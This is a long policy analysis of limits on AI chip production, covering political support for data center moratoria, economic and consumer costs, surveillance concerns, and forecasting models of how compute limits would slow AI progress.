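### What AI companies and their employees want

Governments would also have to overcome opposition at home, especially in the United States. About 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A president who halted chip production would risk many voters' savings.

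AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A limit on chip production could partly solve this problem because it restricts the suppliers, so labs would not have to trust each other to stop buying chips.

Chip limits would better protect labs and cloud companies that already had many chips from new competitors, while Nvidia would lose its main product. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), whereas executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown. In September, several executives signed an agreement with President Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation.

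Many employees at the leading AI companies want the government to do more. On July 28, 2026, they published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it.

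The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that competition would prevent any one company from slowing down. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The Decoder pointed out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. It doesn't ask for a chip limit either, although methods for monitoring chips could be among the tools.

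In a later response to the letter, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended 23 preparatory measures, including prototype verification equipment, a fully verifiable data center and joint guidelines with China through the existing US-China dialogue on AI. If automated AI research became dangerous, IFP would encourage companies to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or useful applications.

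IFP wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, partly to preserve the American lead. But it opposes a broad ban on new data centers and wants Congress to ensure companies can keep building them in the United States. Its proposals would make an agreement on hardware easier to verify without committing the United States to having fewer chips.

### The campaign to stop building data centers

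The American campaign with the most political support is for a moratorium on new AI data centers. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. Its definition of an AI data center covers sites that develop or run AI at scale, and sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI servers need.

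The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, gave workers a share of the economic gains, kept new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, and let communities reject proposed sites.

Despite its name, the bill would also restrict hardware. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The bill doesn't limit chip production. But if officials applied the ban to chips made in Taiwan for American companies, as existing export controls do, Nvidia would lose most of its market, because it could not sell to new or upgraded American data centers or to AI developers in most other countries. Chipmakers would then probably cut production anyway, and Huawei would have less competition abroad.

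The bill has not passed either chamber. The Senate sent Sanders's version to its Commerce Committee on March 25, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, and LegiScan still listed it as pending in committee in August (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium the day she introduced it (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). But a week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the committee's planned vote on data center energy legislation would not include a moratorium.

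Support has since grown. In July, New York adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers, and AI advocates feared that Democrats elsewhere would follow (Long and Webb, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, 2026). Data centers became a major issue in the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

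Some Republicans are sympathetic to a moratorium on data centers. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a national one in November and urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). But Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, remained firmly opposed, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*.

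The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but the Trump administration has pushed for more data centers, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

People who support a moratorium also don't necessarily want fewer chips. Sanders's bill cites warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, but much of the wider campaign is about electricity bills, pollution and noise. Trump has said he would have signed a bill that made technology companies pay for the power plants and other infrastructure their data centers need. Such a law could satisfy many of the campaign's supporters and still let companies buy as many chips as they could power.

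## Who would bear the costs

Supporters of chip limits argue that such limits would harm fewer people than broader bans. Whether that is true depends on how severe the limits are and which ban they are compared with.

Capping annual sales at the level projected for 2026, about 33 million H100-equivalents, would still let the world's stock of 50 million grow by two-thirds in the first year. A halt would leave those 50 million running until they failed. A buyback that removed 90 percent of them would leave about 5 million, fewer than the five leading American labs had at the end of 2025. The entries below are mostly inferences from how the industry works today.

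| Group | Cap at 2026 sales | Halt to new AI chips | Removal of 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | Services keep growing, more slowly | Services continue, then shrink as chips fail | Companies close or ration most services |
| Science and medicine | Higher chip prices | Competition with AI labs for old chips | Dependence on exemptions |
| Buyers of phones and PCs | Perhaps slower price rises | Probably cheaper memory | Cheaper memory, unless shared factories close |
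| Chip workers | Few job losses | Job losses or a move to other chips | The same, with less chance of a recovery |
| Investors | Slower growth | Losses on chipmakers, gains on some chip owners | Losses on both unless governments pay |

### Investment and growth

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier, according to West's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. They expected to spend about $700 billion for the full year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. A halt to new chips would end most of this spending, because few companies would build AI data centers they could not fill.

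The American economy would lose less than these sums suggest, because the United States imports most of the equipment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data center spending had risen 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went to imports. In the model, the spending alone raised GDP by only 0.3 percent. Together with the accompanying stock market boom, it raised GDP by 0.6 percent and cut unemployment by 0.3 percentage point, or roughly half a million people.

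Furman's projections give a rough idea of what a chip limit might cost, though he did not model one. If the extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, the boom will have raised GDP by about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028. If the spending keeps rising by half a percent of GDP each year, the gain will be about 0.7 percent. A cap that stopped the rise would therefore cost about 0.25 percent of GDP, or some $80 billion a year. If the boom ended and the share-price gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, leaving output about $250 billion a year lower.

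Neither result is close to a recession, but Knaan Harpaz expects one, and *We need a hardware moratorium now* cites a Deutsche Bank warning that the United States would have been near recession in 2025 without AI investment. Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi agree with Furman, according to *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (UH News, 2026). Some estimates of AI's contribution are higher. *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites a St. Louis Fed finding that AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Imports may explain part of the gap, since a chip from Taiwan counts as American investment but not as American output.

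A sudden halt could still do more damage than Furman's figures imply. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to produce small effects and does not handle supply chains or the financial system well, and a halt would disrupt both. The largest AI companies raised more than $100 billion of new debt in late 2025, when their investment began to exceed the cash from their operations. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) explains that insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold overlapping pieces of the debt behind the boom, so a broad fall in its value would cause them losses on several holdings at once. But a stress test described by Chicago Booth suggests that the situation is not a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

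Some lenders might even gain. Columbia Business School reports that financiers are exploring loans against AI chips, much as they lend against aircraft. A halt would raise the value of that collateral by making installed chips scarce, but a half-finished data center with no chips would be worth much less.

The workers most exposed to a halt are outside the United States. Furman assumes that the United States imports nearly 90 percent of the computers for its data centers but only about 10 percent of the construction work. Chip and memory workers in Taiwan and South Korea would therefore lose the most factory work, while construction workers would bear much of the American loss. Some factories could switch to other chips, but not under Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry, and their engineers would then have to find other work.

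Other parts of the economy might benefit from a halt. Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, argues that AI's demand for capital raises the cost of finance and crowds out investment elsewhere. Furman reports that American private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and that spending on factory construction fell 22 percent in a year. AI is probably not the only cause of these declines, but a halt would free some money and builders for other projects.

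### AI services, science and medicine

A halt would not switch off any existing AI service, and for a while companies might serve more people with the same chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of AI output per token, which is a word or part of a word, falls about 40-fold a year, while the price of a given amount of chip performance falls only 30 percent. Most of the decline must therefore come from improvements other than cheaper hardware, such as better methods and smaller models, and these could continue without new chips. But demand is growing, and if a fifth of the chips failed each year, only about 16 million of the 50 million would still work after five years.

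Removing most chips would hurt users at once. The damage to production might be modest today. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity is still small. But these Federal Reserve economists think large and lasting productivity gains are likely, and that AI is already speeding up research. They cite its use in protein science and in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Losing gains like these could be the largest economic cost of a long limit, and Furman's estimates do not include it.

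Scientists and doctors also use AI chips for work that poses no obvious danger. Knaan Harpaz lists weather modeling, medical imaging and scientific computing among the fields that a halt would disrupt. Existing machines would keep running, but a hospital or university that needed to replace one would have to bid against AI companies for used hardware. Governments could reserve chips for such users, but someone would then have to check that they did not train AI models on the chips or rent them out.

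### Memory for phones and computers

AI already imposes costs on people who buy other electronics. Phones and PCs need DRAM, which holds data while a device is working, and NAND, which stores it when the power is off. Data centers need both, and the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips is a form of DRAM. A few companies make nearly all of this memory in the same limited factory space. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) calls this a "zero-sum game", in which a wafer used for an Nvidia chip's memory is unavailable to phone and laptop makers.

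Making memory for AI chips can leave much less for consumer devices. A Micron executive told ABI Research, in *AI’s Brutal Trade-off*, that each extra bit of high-bandwidth memory means making three fewer bits of ordinary DRAM. At that rate, the 80 gigabytes in one H100 displace about 240 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 20 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

AI customers have secured about half of the world's DRAM and NAND capacity, according to an IDC forecast summarized in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. It also expects PC shipments in 2027 to be the lowest since 2005. The poorest buyers will lose most, because shipments of phones under $200 are expected to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. In the second quarter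 of 2026, DRAM prices rose 47 percent and NAND prices 63 percent (TechSpot, *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*, 2026). Apple then raised some prices by about 20 percent and blamed demand from AI data centers, according to KEYT.

The shortage also hurts chip companies outside AI. Wang (2026) forecasts that the surge in memory prices will cut shipments of the main processors for phones by nearly 20 percent in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate that AI added 0.3 percentage points to annual US core PCE inflation, the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of underlying price rises.

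A halt to new AI chips would probably make phones and computers cheaper than they would otherwise be, though this is an inference. SamMobile (2026) reports a Samsung adviser's warning that lower AI investment could reduce memory demand, and concludes that prices would fall as a result. Williams argues in *AI memory squeeze could end in relief for RAM buyers* that a glut would hurt manufacturers but help PC builders and device makers. Both sources discuss a market downturn rather than a government limit.

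The relief might be slow or incomplete. AI companies have long-term contracts for memory, which governments would have to cancel or wait out. Analysts don't expect PC sales to rebound even if the AI boom slows (Hunt, 2026, *Think PC prices are bad now?*). A cap on calculating speed alone might not free much memory, because designers could respond by adding more memory to each chip.

Memory makers would earn less if memory prices fell. SK Hynix has committed about $15 billion to new facilities at Yongin in South Korea, and Samsung plans to spend more than 110 trillion won on factories and research in 2026. A halt would leave them with much more capacity than phone and PC makers need.

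### The argument over surveillance

Some critics worry more about the power needed to enforce a limit than about prices. A specialist in AI computing who advised the US government on chip export controls argues that strict control of the world's compute would give immense power to whoever ran it. If democracy is already weakening, leaders might use that power to make their rule permanent. The specialist thinks this could be worse than human extinction, and that strict controls might therefore add more risk than they remove.

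The critic's argument depends on a difference between AI chips and uranium, which supporters of restrictions often compare. In large quantities, uranium is useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, and the same chip can predict how proteins fold or train a dangerous model. To stop only the dangerous work, someone has to know what the chips are being used for. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to do that without intruding on everyone else, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic still accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers, but objects more strongly as the controls become more severe.

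In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, guessed that Plan A's chip rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. He was replying to people who had called the rules a surveillance state, and he compared Plan A to the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Under those rules, factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and guard their stock. Most people never notice the rules, and Xanax is still cheap, at $14 for a month's supply. He argued that chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

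Alexander also argued that much of this monitoring already exists. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. The US export rule of January 2026 requires chipmakers to vet their buyers and check security at the sites where the chips go, but it covers only sales to China, whereas Plan A would cover everyone.

He conceded several costs:

- The chip industry would go from average to among the most heavily regulated. His own guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile of American industries, while a chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th.
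- Governments might have to tax consumer hardware for a time if its output grew very fast.
- Companies could no longer train new open models.
- Controlled medicines also show how such rules go wrong, with paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages.

Alexander's comparison works well for the supply chain, because governments can inspect a few factories and several thousand data centers without watching ordinary people, and they already carry out similar inspections in other industries. It works less well inside a data center, because a pharmacist dispensing Xanax doesn't need to know the patient's thoughts, but Plan A's auditors have to verify that a data center is running the code it declared. Sealed computers and random checks might let them do so without reading customers' data. Until those tools are ready, the critic's objection about intrusion still applies to any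 rule that depends on how people use chips.

A production limit largely avoids the privacy problem because inspectors don't ask what a chip is for, but it makes chips scarcer for harmless and dangerous users alike. Governments can reduce that harm by exempting science or medicine, but they would then have to check what people do with their chips.

Alexander also says little in his reply about the severest limits. He defends a plan in which companies keep making chips and customers keep using them. His example of a policy with terrible side effects is the ban on cocaine, which led to police raids without warning, drug-sniffing dogs at airports and armed cartels. A government trying to remove most of the world's AI chips would be closer to that case than to Xanax. Each remaining chip would be worth far more to smugglers and covert projects, so the police would have a stronger reason to search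 for it. Krueger answers that a world without the necessary chips would need less surveillance in the long run. That may be true once nearly all the chips are gone, but the government would first have to find them.

### Owners of existing chips

A halt would make existing chips more valuable, and most of the gain would go to the five large technology companies that own most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent from them and others, would probably pay much higher prices when their contracts ended. Universities and new companies would be worse off, because they have no large contracts to delay the increase.

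One supporter, Knaan Harpaz, argues that a halt would restrict open-source projects, which have to buy or rent chips, more than labs with their own clusters. He considers this an advantage because open models are hard to control. A cap would restrict newcomers less, since they could still bid for each year's chips, but whoever allocated the quota would have great influence over which companies and countries could compete.

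A freeze would also leave countries unequal, because most of the world's chips would stay in the United States. Less powerful governments would then depend on American companies for access to AI, and an American president could threaten to cut off that access.

Plan A tries to spread this power by giving smaller countries a share of compute in return for joining, and by requiring companies to publish their research methods so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. The AI Futures Project hopes that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading lab's compute. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could ban open models and skip the publishing requirement. He also points out that power may become concentrated even without a chip limit, if one company wins the race to build superintelligence or comes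 to dominate AI as Google dominates search. A limit that slowed that company could eventually leave power less concentrated, even if it made chip owners richer at first.

If governments bought back the chips, taxpayers would pay for these owners' gains. At about $40,000 per H100, 45 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.8 trillion, or about two years of current American spending on data centers and their equipment. A fair price might be far lower, because older chips are worth less and newer models offer more performance for the money. But if governments announced a halt first, scarcity would raise the price. Governments could instead confiscate the chips, but then shareholders, lenders and pension savers would bear the loss.

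### Compared with a training pause

A training pause would leave all of these chips in place. Companies could keep selling access to existing models, scientists could run simulations, and Nvidia could sell chips to both. The pause would directly burden only developers planning runs above the threshold. A threshold near the size of the largest current runs would affect only a handful of companies, although MIRI's much lower limit would affect many more. Investors who had bought shares in the hope of much better models would still lose money.

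A halt to new chips would directly affect more people than a pause on AI training, because it would restrict inference and weather forecasting along with training and chatbots. Supporters' claim that chip limits harm fewer people is more plausible when the alternative is a ban on algorithm research, which could make ordinary scientific work illegal, or a shutdown of AI services.

Phone buyers might prefer a halt in AI chip production to a pause in training. A pause would leave companies free to buy memory for inference, so the memory shortage would probably last longer. People with confidential data in a data center might also prefer a limit on production, because inspectors enforcing a pause would have to check what the center's chips were computing.

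## How much fewer chips would slow AI

A halt to chip production leaves existing chips in use, so its effect on AI builds up slowly as labs go without the new chips they would have bought. How much it slows AI depends on how fast compute would otherwise have grown, how long the halt lasts, and how much AI progress relies on growing compute.

### How the gap builds up

Suppose the world's stock of AI compute would otherwise triple each year, as it did in 2025. After one year of a halt, the world has a third of the compute it would have had. After two years it has a ninth, and after three years one twenty-seventh. The table applies the same trend to other limits, starting from 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

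| Limit | Shortfall after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 2026 sales (33 million a year) | 1.8-fold | 3.9-fold | 9-fold |
| Cap at 2025 sales (13 million a year) | 2.4-fold | 5.9-fold | 15-fold |
| Halt | 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| Removal of 90 percent, then a halt | 30-fold | 90-fold | 270-fold |

Capping AI chip sales at their 2025 level would have a large effect within three years, even though it seems mild. The total stock of chips would still grow by 78 percent in that time, but it would be one-fifteenth the size it would have reached if the trend had continued and multiplied it by 27. Only removing existing chips would have a large effect immediately.

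These figures assume that no chips wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the three-year shortfall after a halt would be 37-fold instead of 27-fold.

The leading labs could delay the effect by outbidding other users for chips, but not for long. If the five largest American developers had bought everyone else's chips at the end of 2025, their compute would have grown by a factor of 2 to 2.6, which is equal to between seven and eleven months of growth if compute triples every year. A lab could also move chips from inference to research, but it would lose the revenue from its customers.

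The shortfall would also be smaller if compute were going to grow more slowly anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says a slowdown is likely soon, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before committing hundreds of billions of dollars more. Two forecasters who compared their figures online agreed on an estimate of about 1.55-fold annual growth for the largest training systems after 2028, if AI doesn't transform the economy before then. At that rate, a three-year halt would leave compute less than 4-fold below trend.

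### Smaller training runs and fewer experiments

A chip shortage limits both the size of training runs and the number of experiments labs can run to find better methods. Most of the disagreement is about how much running fewer experiments would slow AI.

A model of both effects comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. The research organization METR found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

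task length = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be almost any smooth function that turns effective compute into task length. λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the methods get better.

In these equations, the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If compute grows half as fast, task length grows half as fast too.

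The extreme case is a complete halt to growth in experiment compute. For illustration, assume that β = 1 and that algorithms are improving 3.5-fold a year when the halt begins, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues estimate. Efficiency would then rise by the same absolute amount each year instead of multiplying. After ten years, algorithms would be about 13 times as efficient as at the start, a gain that would have taken two years at the old pace.

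That result is so severe because only compute limits research in the model. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster on the chips they already have. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the second equation, which lets algorithms keep improving without more compute as long as the number of researchers grows.

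They also tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose roughly linearly with compute, and a single slope shared by both families explained about 91 percent of the variation within them. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive. The test bears only on the first equation. Because it held algorithms constant, it can't show whether experiments drive algorithmic progress.

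The historical record can't settle that either, since compute, research staff and algorithms all grew together.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. For the same reason, a chip limit would delay the nearest dangerous capabilities least.

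### A halt in 2027 or in 2029

The AI Futures Project introduced a more detailed forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model includes human researchers and lets AI take over more of the research as it improves. One of its main milestones is the automated coder. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches this milestone when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

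In 2026, during an online discussion of Bernie Sanders's data center moratorium, a member of the project's team used the model to calculate what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing. The calculation used Daniel Kokotajlo's parameter values.

| | No halt | Growth stops at the start of 2027 | Growth stops at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2030 | 2039 | March 2031 |
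| Time from there to superintelligence | 1.33 years | Well over 5 years | About 4 years |

The earlier halt slows progress toward the automated coder by a factor of about four. The later halt slows it by less than a factor of two, but still triples the time from automated coder to superintelligence. That period may matter more to people who want time to check each new generation of AI before it builds the next.

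The team member also reconstructed the fourfold slowdown with simpler arithmetic:

1. Without a halt, experiment compute grows about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030. Human labor grows about twofold, slowing to 1.5-fold.
2. Ten times more experiment compute yields about 2.5 times more research effort. A normal year's growth in compute therefore raises effort by 30 to 55 percent.
3. A hundred times more labor yields about three times more effort, so a normal year's growth in labor raises effort by only 10 to 20 percent.
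4. Compute is therefore responsible for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and a halt leaves the other 30 percent.
5. Software progress slows toward 30 percent of its normal rate. This takes years, because at first labs can run as many experiments as before. Over the first 12 years, the average is about half the normal rate.
6. Training compute, which supplies roughly the other half of AI progress, stops growing altogether. Half of one half is a quarter, so AI advances at about a quarter of its normal speed.

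Another participant had reached the same answer by guessing that about half of algorithmic progress depends on hardware growth. Both calculations rest on judgments about how research works, so their agreement gives the answer only limited support. The figure of 2.5 in the second step comes from interviews and surveys.

The 70 percent share is fairly robust to that figure. If ten times as much compute multiplied research effort by only 1.5, compute would still supply about half of the growth in effort. If it multiplied effort by five, the share would be about 80 percent.

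The last step is more sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, algorithms supply 44 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Halving that contribution and eliminating compute growth would make progress 4.6 times slower. But the project's later work estimates current software progress at perhaps tenfold a year. At that rate, algorithms supply 59 percent of the growth, and progress would be 3.4 times slower.

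Timing matters even more. A halt at the start of 2029, about 14 months before the automated coder arrives in the model, has little effect because labs already have most of the compute they would have used to develop it.

These dates rest on an outdated forecast. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the newer forecast is right, a halt at the start of 2027, now only weeks away, would come about 18 months before the milestone instead of more than three years. That is much closer to the table's 2029 case, which has a one-year delay, than to the case with a nine-year delay, so the nine-year figure would be a poor guide to what a halt would achieve today.

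### Removing nine-tenths of the compute

The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of a much larger shock. In *Plan A*, a July 2026 list of topics for further research, its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research and development compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

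This estimate compares a developer that keeps all its compute at a certain milestone with one that loses 90 percent of it. Compute stays fixed afterward in both cases, so the sixfold slowdown is in addition to any slowdown from halting compute growth. The cut applies equally to experiments, final training runs, and the AI agents that do research, which also need chips.

To make the estimate, the team had to change how its model counted effective compute. Earlier versions multiplied all the compute a developer had ever used for training by the efficiency of its latest algorithms. A new algorithm therefore increased the effective compute of past training runs too, so the model understated how much a loss of chips would slow AI progress. In the new version, an algorithm's efficiency gain applies only to compute the developer uses after discovering it.

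After the cut, progress at first falls tenfold. It then partly recovers, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing chips. The lasting slowdown, N, follows from two numbers:

N = (k × 10^r)^(1/(1+r))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls when compute falls tenfold, and r measures how fast improvements get harder to find. With k = 2.5 and r = 1, N is 5. By the time the smaller project reaches a given capability, its algorithms are twice as efficient as the larger project's were when it reached the same capability. With a tenth of the compute and twice the efficiency, it advances at a fifth of the speed. Its research effort is 2.5 times lower, and the next improvement is twice as hard to find because its algorithms are twice as efficient, so its software also improves at a fifth of the speed.

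The formula gives a slowdown between 2.5-fold, if improvements never get harder to find, and almost tenfold, if they get harder extremely quickly. The lower limit equals the loss of research effort, so the slowdown could fall outside this range if the figure of 2.5 is wrong.

The team ran the full model many times with different assumptions. With the median parameters, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6, varying little with the capability level at which the cut occurred. A cut two years before the automated coder gave a slowdown of about 5. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

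This estimate applies to a buyback of most chips or to Vitalik Buterin's plan to switch them off remotely, but not to a limit on production. If compute would otherwise triple every year, halting production would leave it at a tenth of what it would otherwise have been after about two years, but labs would still have as many chips as when the halt began.

In the model, the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes four years after a 2029 halt. If the sixfold factor applied to that step, it would take about 24 years. This estimate is crude, because the two results come from different versions of the model, but it suggests why people who want decades of delay, such as David Krueger, propose dismantling existing chips as well as stopping new ones.

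Even a 90 percent cut in compute can have little effect if it comes late. Someone outside the project used its framework to model the leading lab losing 90 percent of its compute, combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. The modeled delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years if the attack came early, but only six months if it came shortly before the system would have finished training.

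### How much compute past discoveries needed

None of these models covers how much compute researchers used to make particular discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. Peter Barnett works at MIRI, which favors strict limits on chips, but his results count against relying on chip limits alone.

Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the main stage of training, which uses large amounts of data. He then used the innovations' original papers to estimate the total compute of the reported experiments and the speed of the hardware.

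Many of the experiments were small. The transformer experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, and a single H100 could repeat them in a day or two. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total compute, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, and a short test was enough to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware at once. The experiments behind ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

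Barnett next found that limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Limiting their total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half. MIRI's treaty starts to apply to clusters at 16 H100s, so even its strict hardware rules would have left many of these innovations possible. This helps explain why the treaty also restricts research.

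A production halt would restrict labs far less than either cap. If a typical discovery needs a thousand H100s, as Barnett's trend implies for the median in 2028, a lab with a million of them could still run hundreds of such projects at once. The halt would limit how many ideas the lab could try and how large its tests could be.

That limit might tighten over time. The compute used for innovations that needed substantial amounts of it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent range 1.9 to 3.4). If future discoveries require that growth, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would have enough compute for 2.5 times fewer of them each year, or about 16 times fewer after three years. But researchers may have used more compute mainly because they had it. Barnett found that experiments on larger hardware also used more total compute, which fits either explanation.

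His figures could understate the compute that discovery needs. Papers usually leave out failed experiments, and many leave out later tests at the scale of a commercial model, where a promising method can stop helping. The study also doesn't cover secret methods from companies such as OpenAI and Google, or the later stages of training. Developers now spend much more compute in those stages on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems.

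On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it, so they could probably have made the same discoveries with less.

Barnett also counted every innovation equally. If the half that needed more than eight H100s produced most of the improvement in efficiency, a cap would have slowed progress by much more than his count suggests. He proposes measuring how much each innovation improved efficiency. Until someone does that, his study is strong evidence that scarce chips wouldn't stop algorithmic progress, but only weak evidence of how much they would slow it.

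### Whether researchers would adapt

Some people expect a smaller effect than the AI Futures Model gives. One participant in the discussion of Sanders's moratorium guessed that a worldwide stop to the production of all CPUs and GPUs would multiply the time until AI can fully replace human workers by 1.3 to 3, adding a few years at most. The participant reasoned that the world may already have enough chips for AI that is far better than people at most things, even if it has odd weaknesses. They also saw algorithmic progress as a long series of small trials by researchers, which would continue.

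The sceptic's guess has no formal model behind it, but it is compatible with the AI Futures Model for a halt about a year before the automated coder. The model's slowdown in that case is just under twofold, well inside the sceptic's range. The two clearly differ only for a halt several years before the automated coder. For a milestone 18 months away, the sceptic's range means a delay of five months to three years.

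Another participant worried that labs would put more effort into algorithms if they could no longer improve their models just by buying chips. Labs would surely adapt, and they could run smaller trials and stop unpromising ones sooner. But they already have strong reasons to look for better algorithms. One reply was that researchers now choose the methods that give the most insight per month, even when these waste compute. With fewer chips, they would get more insight from each chip but probably less each month. If so, these adaptations would reduce the slowdown but not reverse it.

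Supporters of a halt also argue that discovering a method may take more hardware than running it. Engineers who already had the design for a superhuman AI might fit it into one data center after years of work, but researchers may need to build larger models and study how they fail before they find that design. Sceptics reply that data centers are already very large. A radically more efficient method could also make past trends a poor guide for everyone.

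As AI does more of the research, labor becomes cheaper and faster, so a lab could design more experiments than its chips can run. The AI Futures Model assumes that extra coding labor alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold. If that ceiling is about right, chips become the bottleneck during an intelligence explosion, and limiting them would slow AI more than it does now. Limiting chips would matter less if AI could choose much better experiments or predict their results without running them.

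### Measured inputs and judgments

The estimates combine some quantities that researchers have measured with others that they have had to guess.

| Input | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the stock of AI compute | Company reports and sales estimates | Estimated from data |
| Compute used in published experiments | Barnett's reading of the original papers | Estimated from data, but incomplete |
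| Effect of training compute on task length | Tests on two families of models | Measured, with few models |
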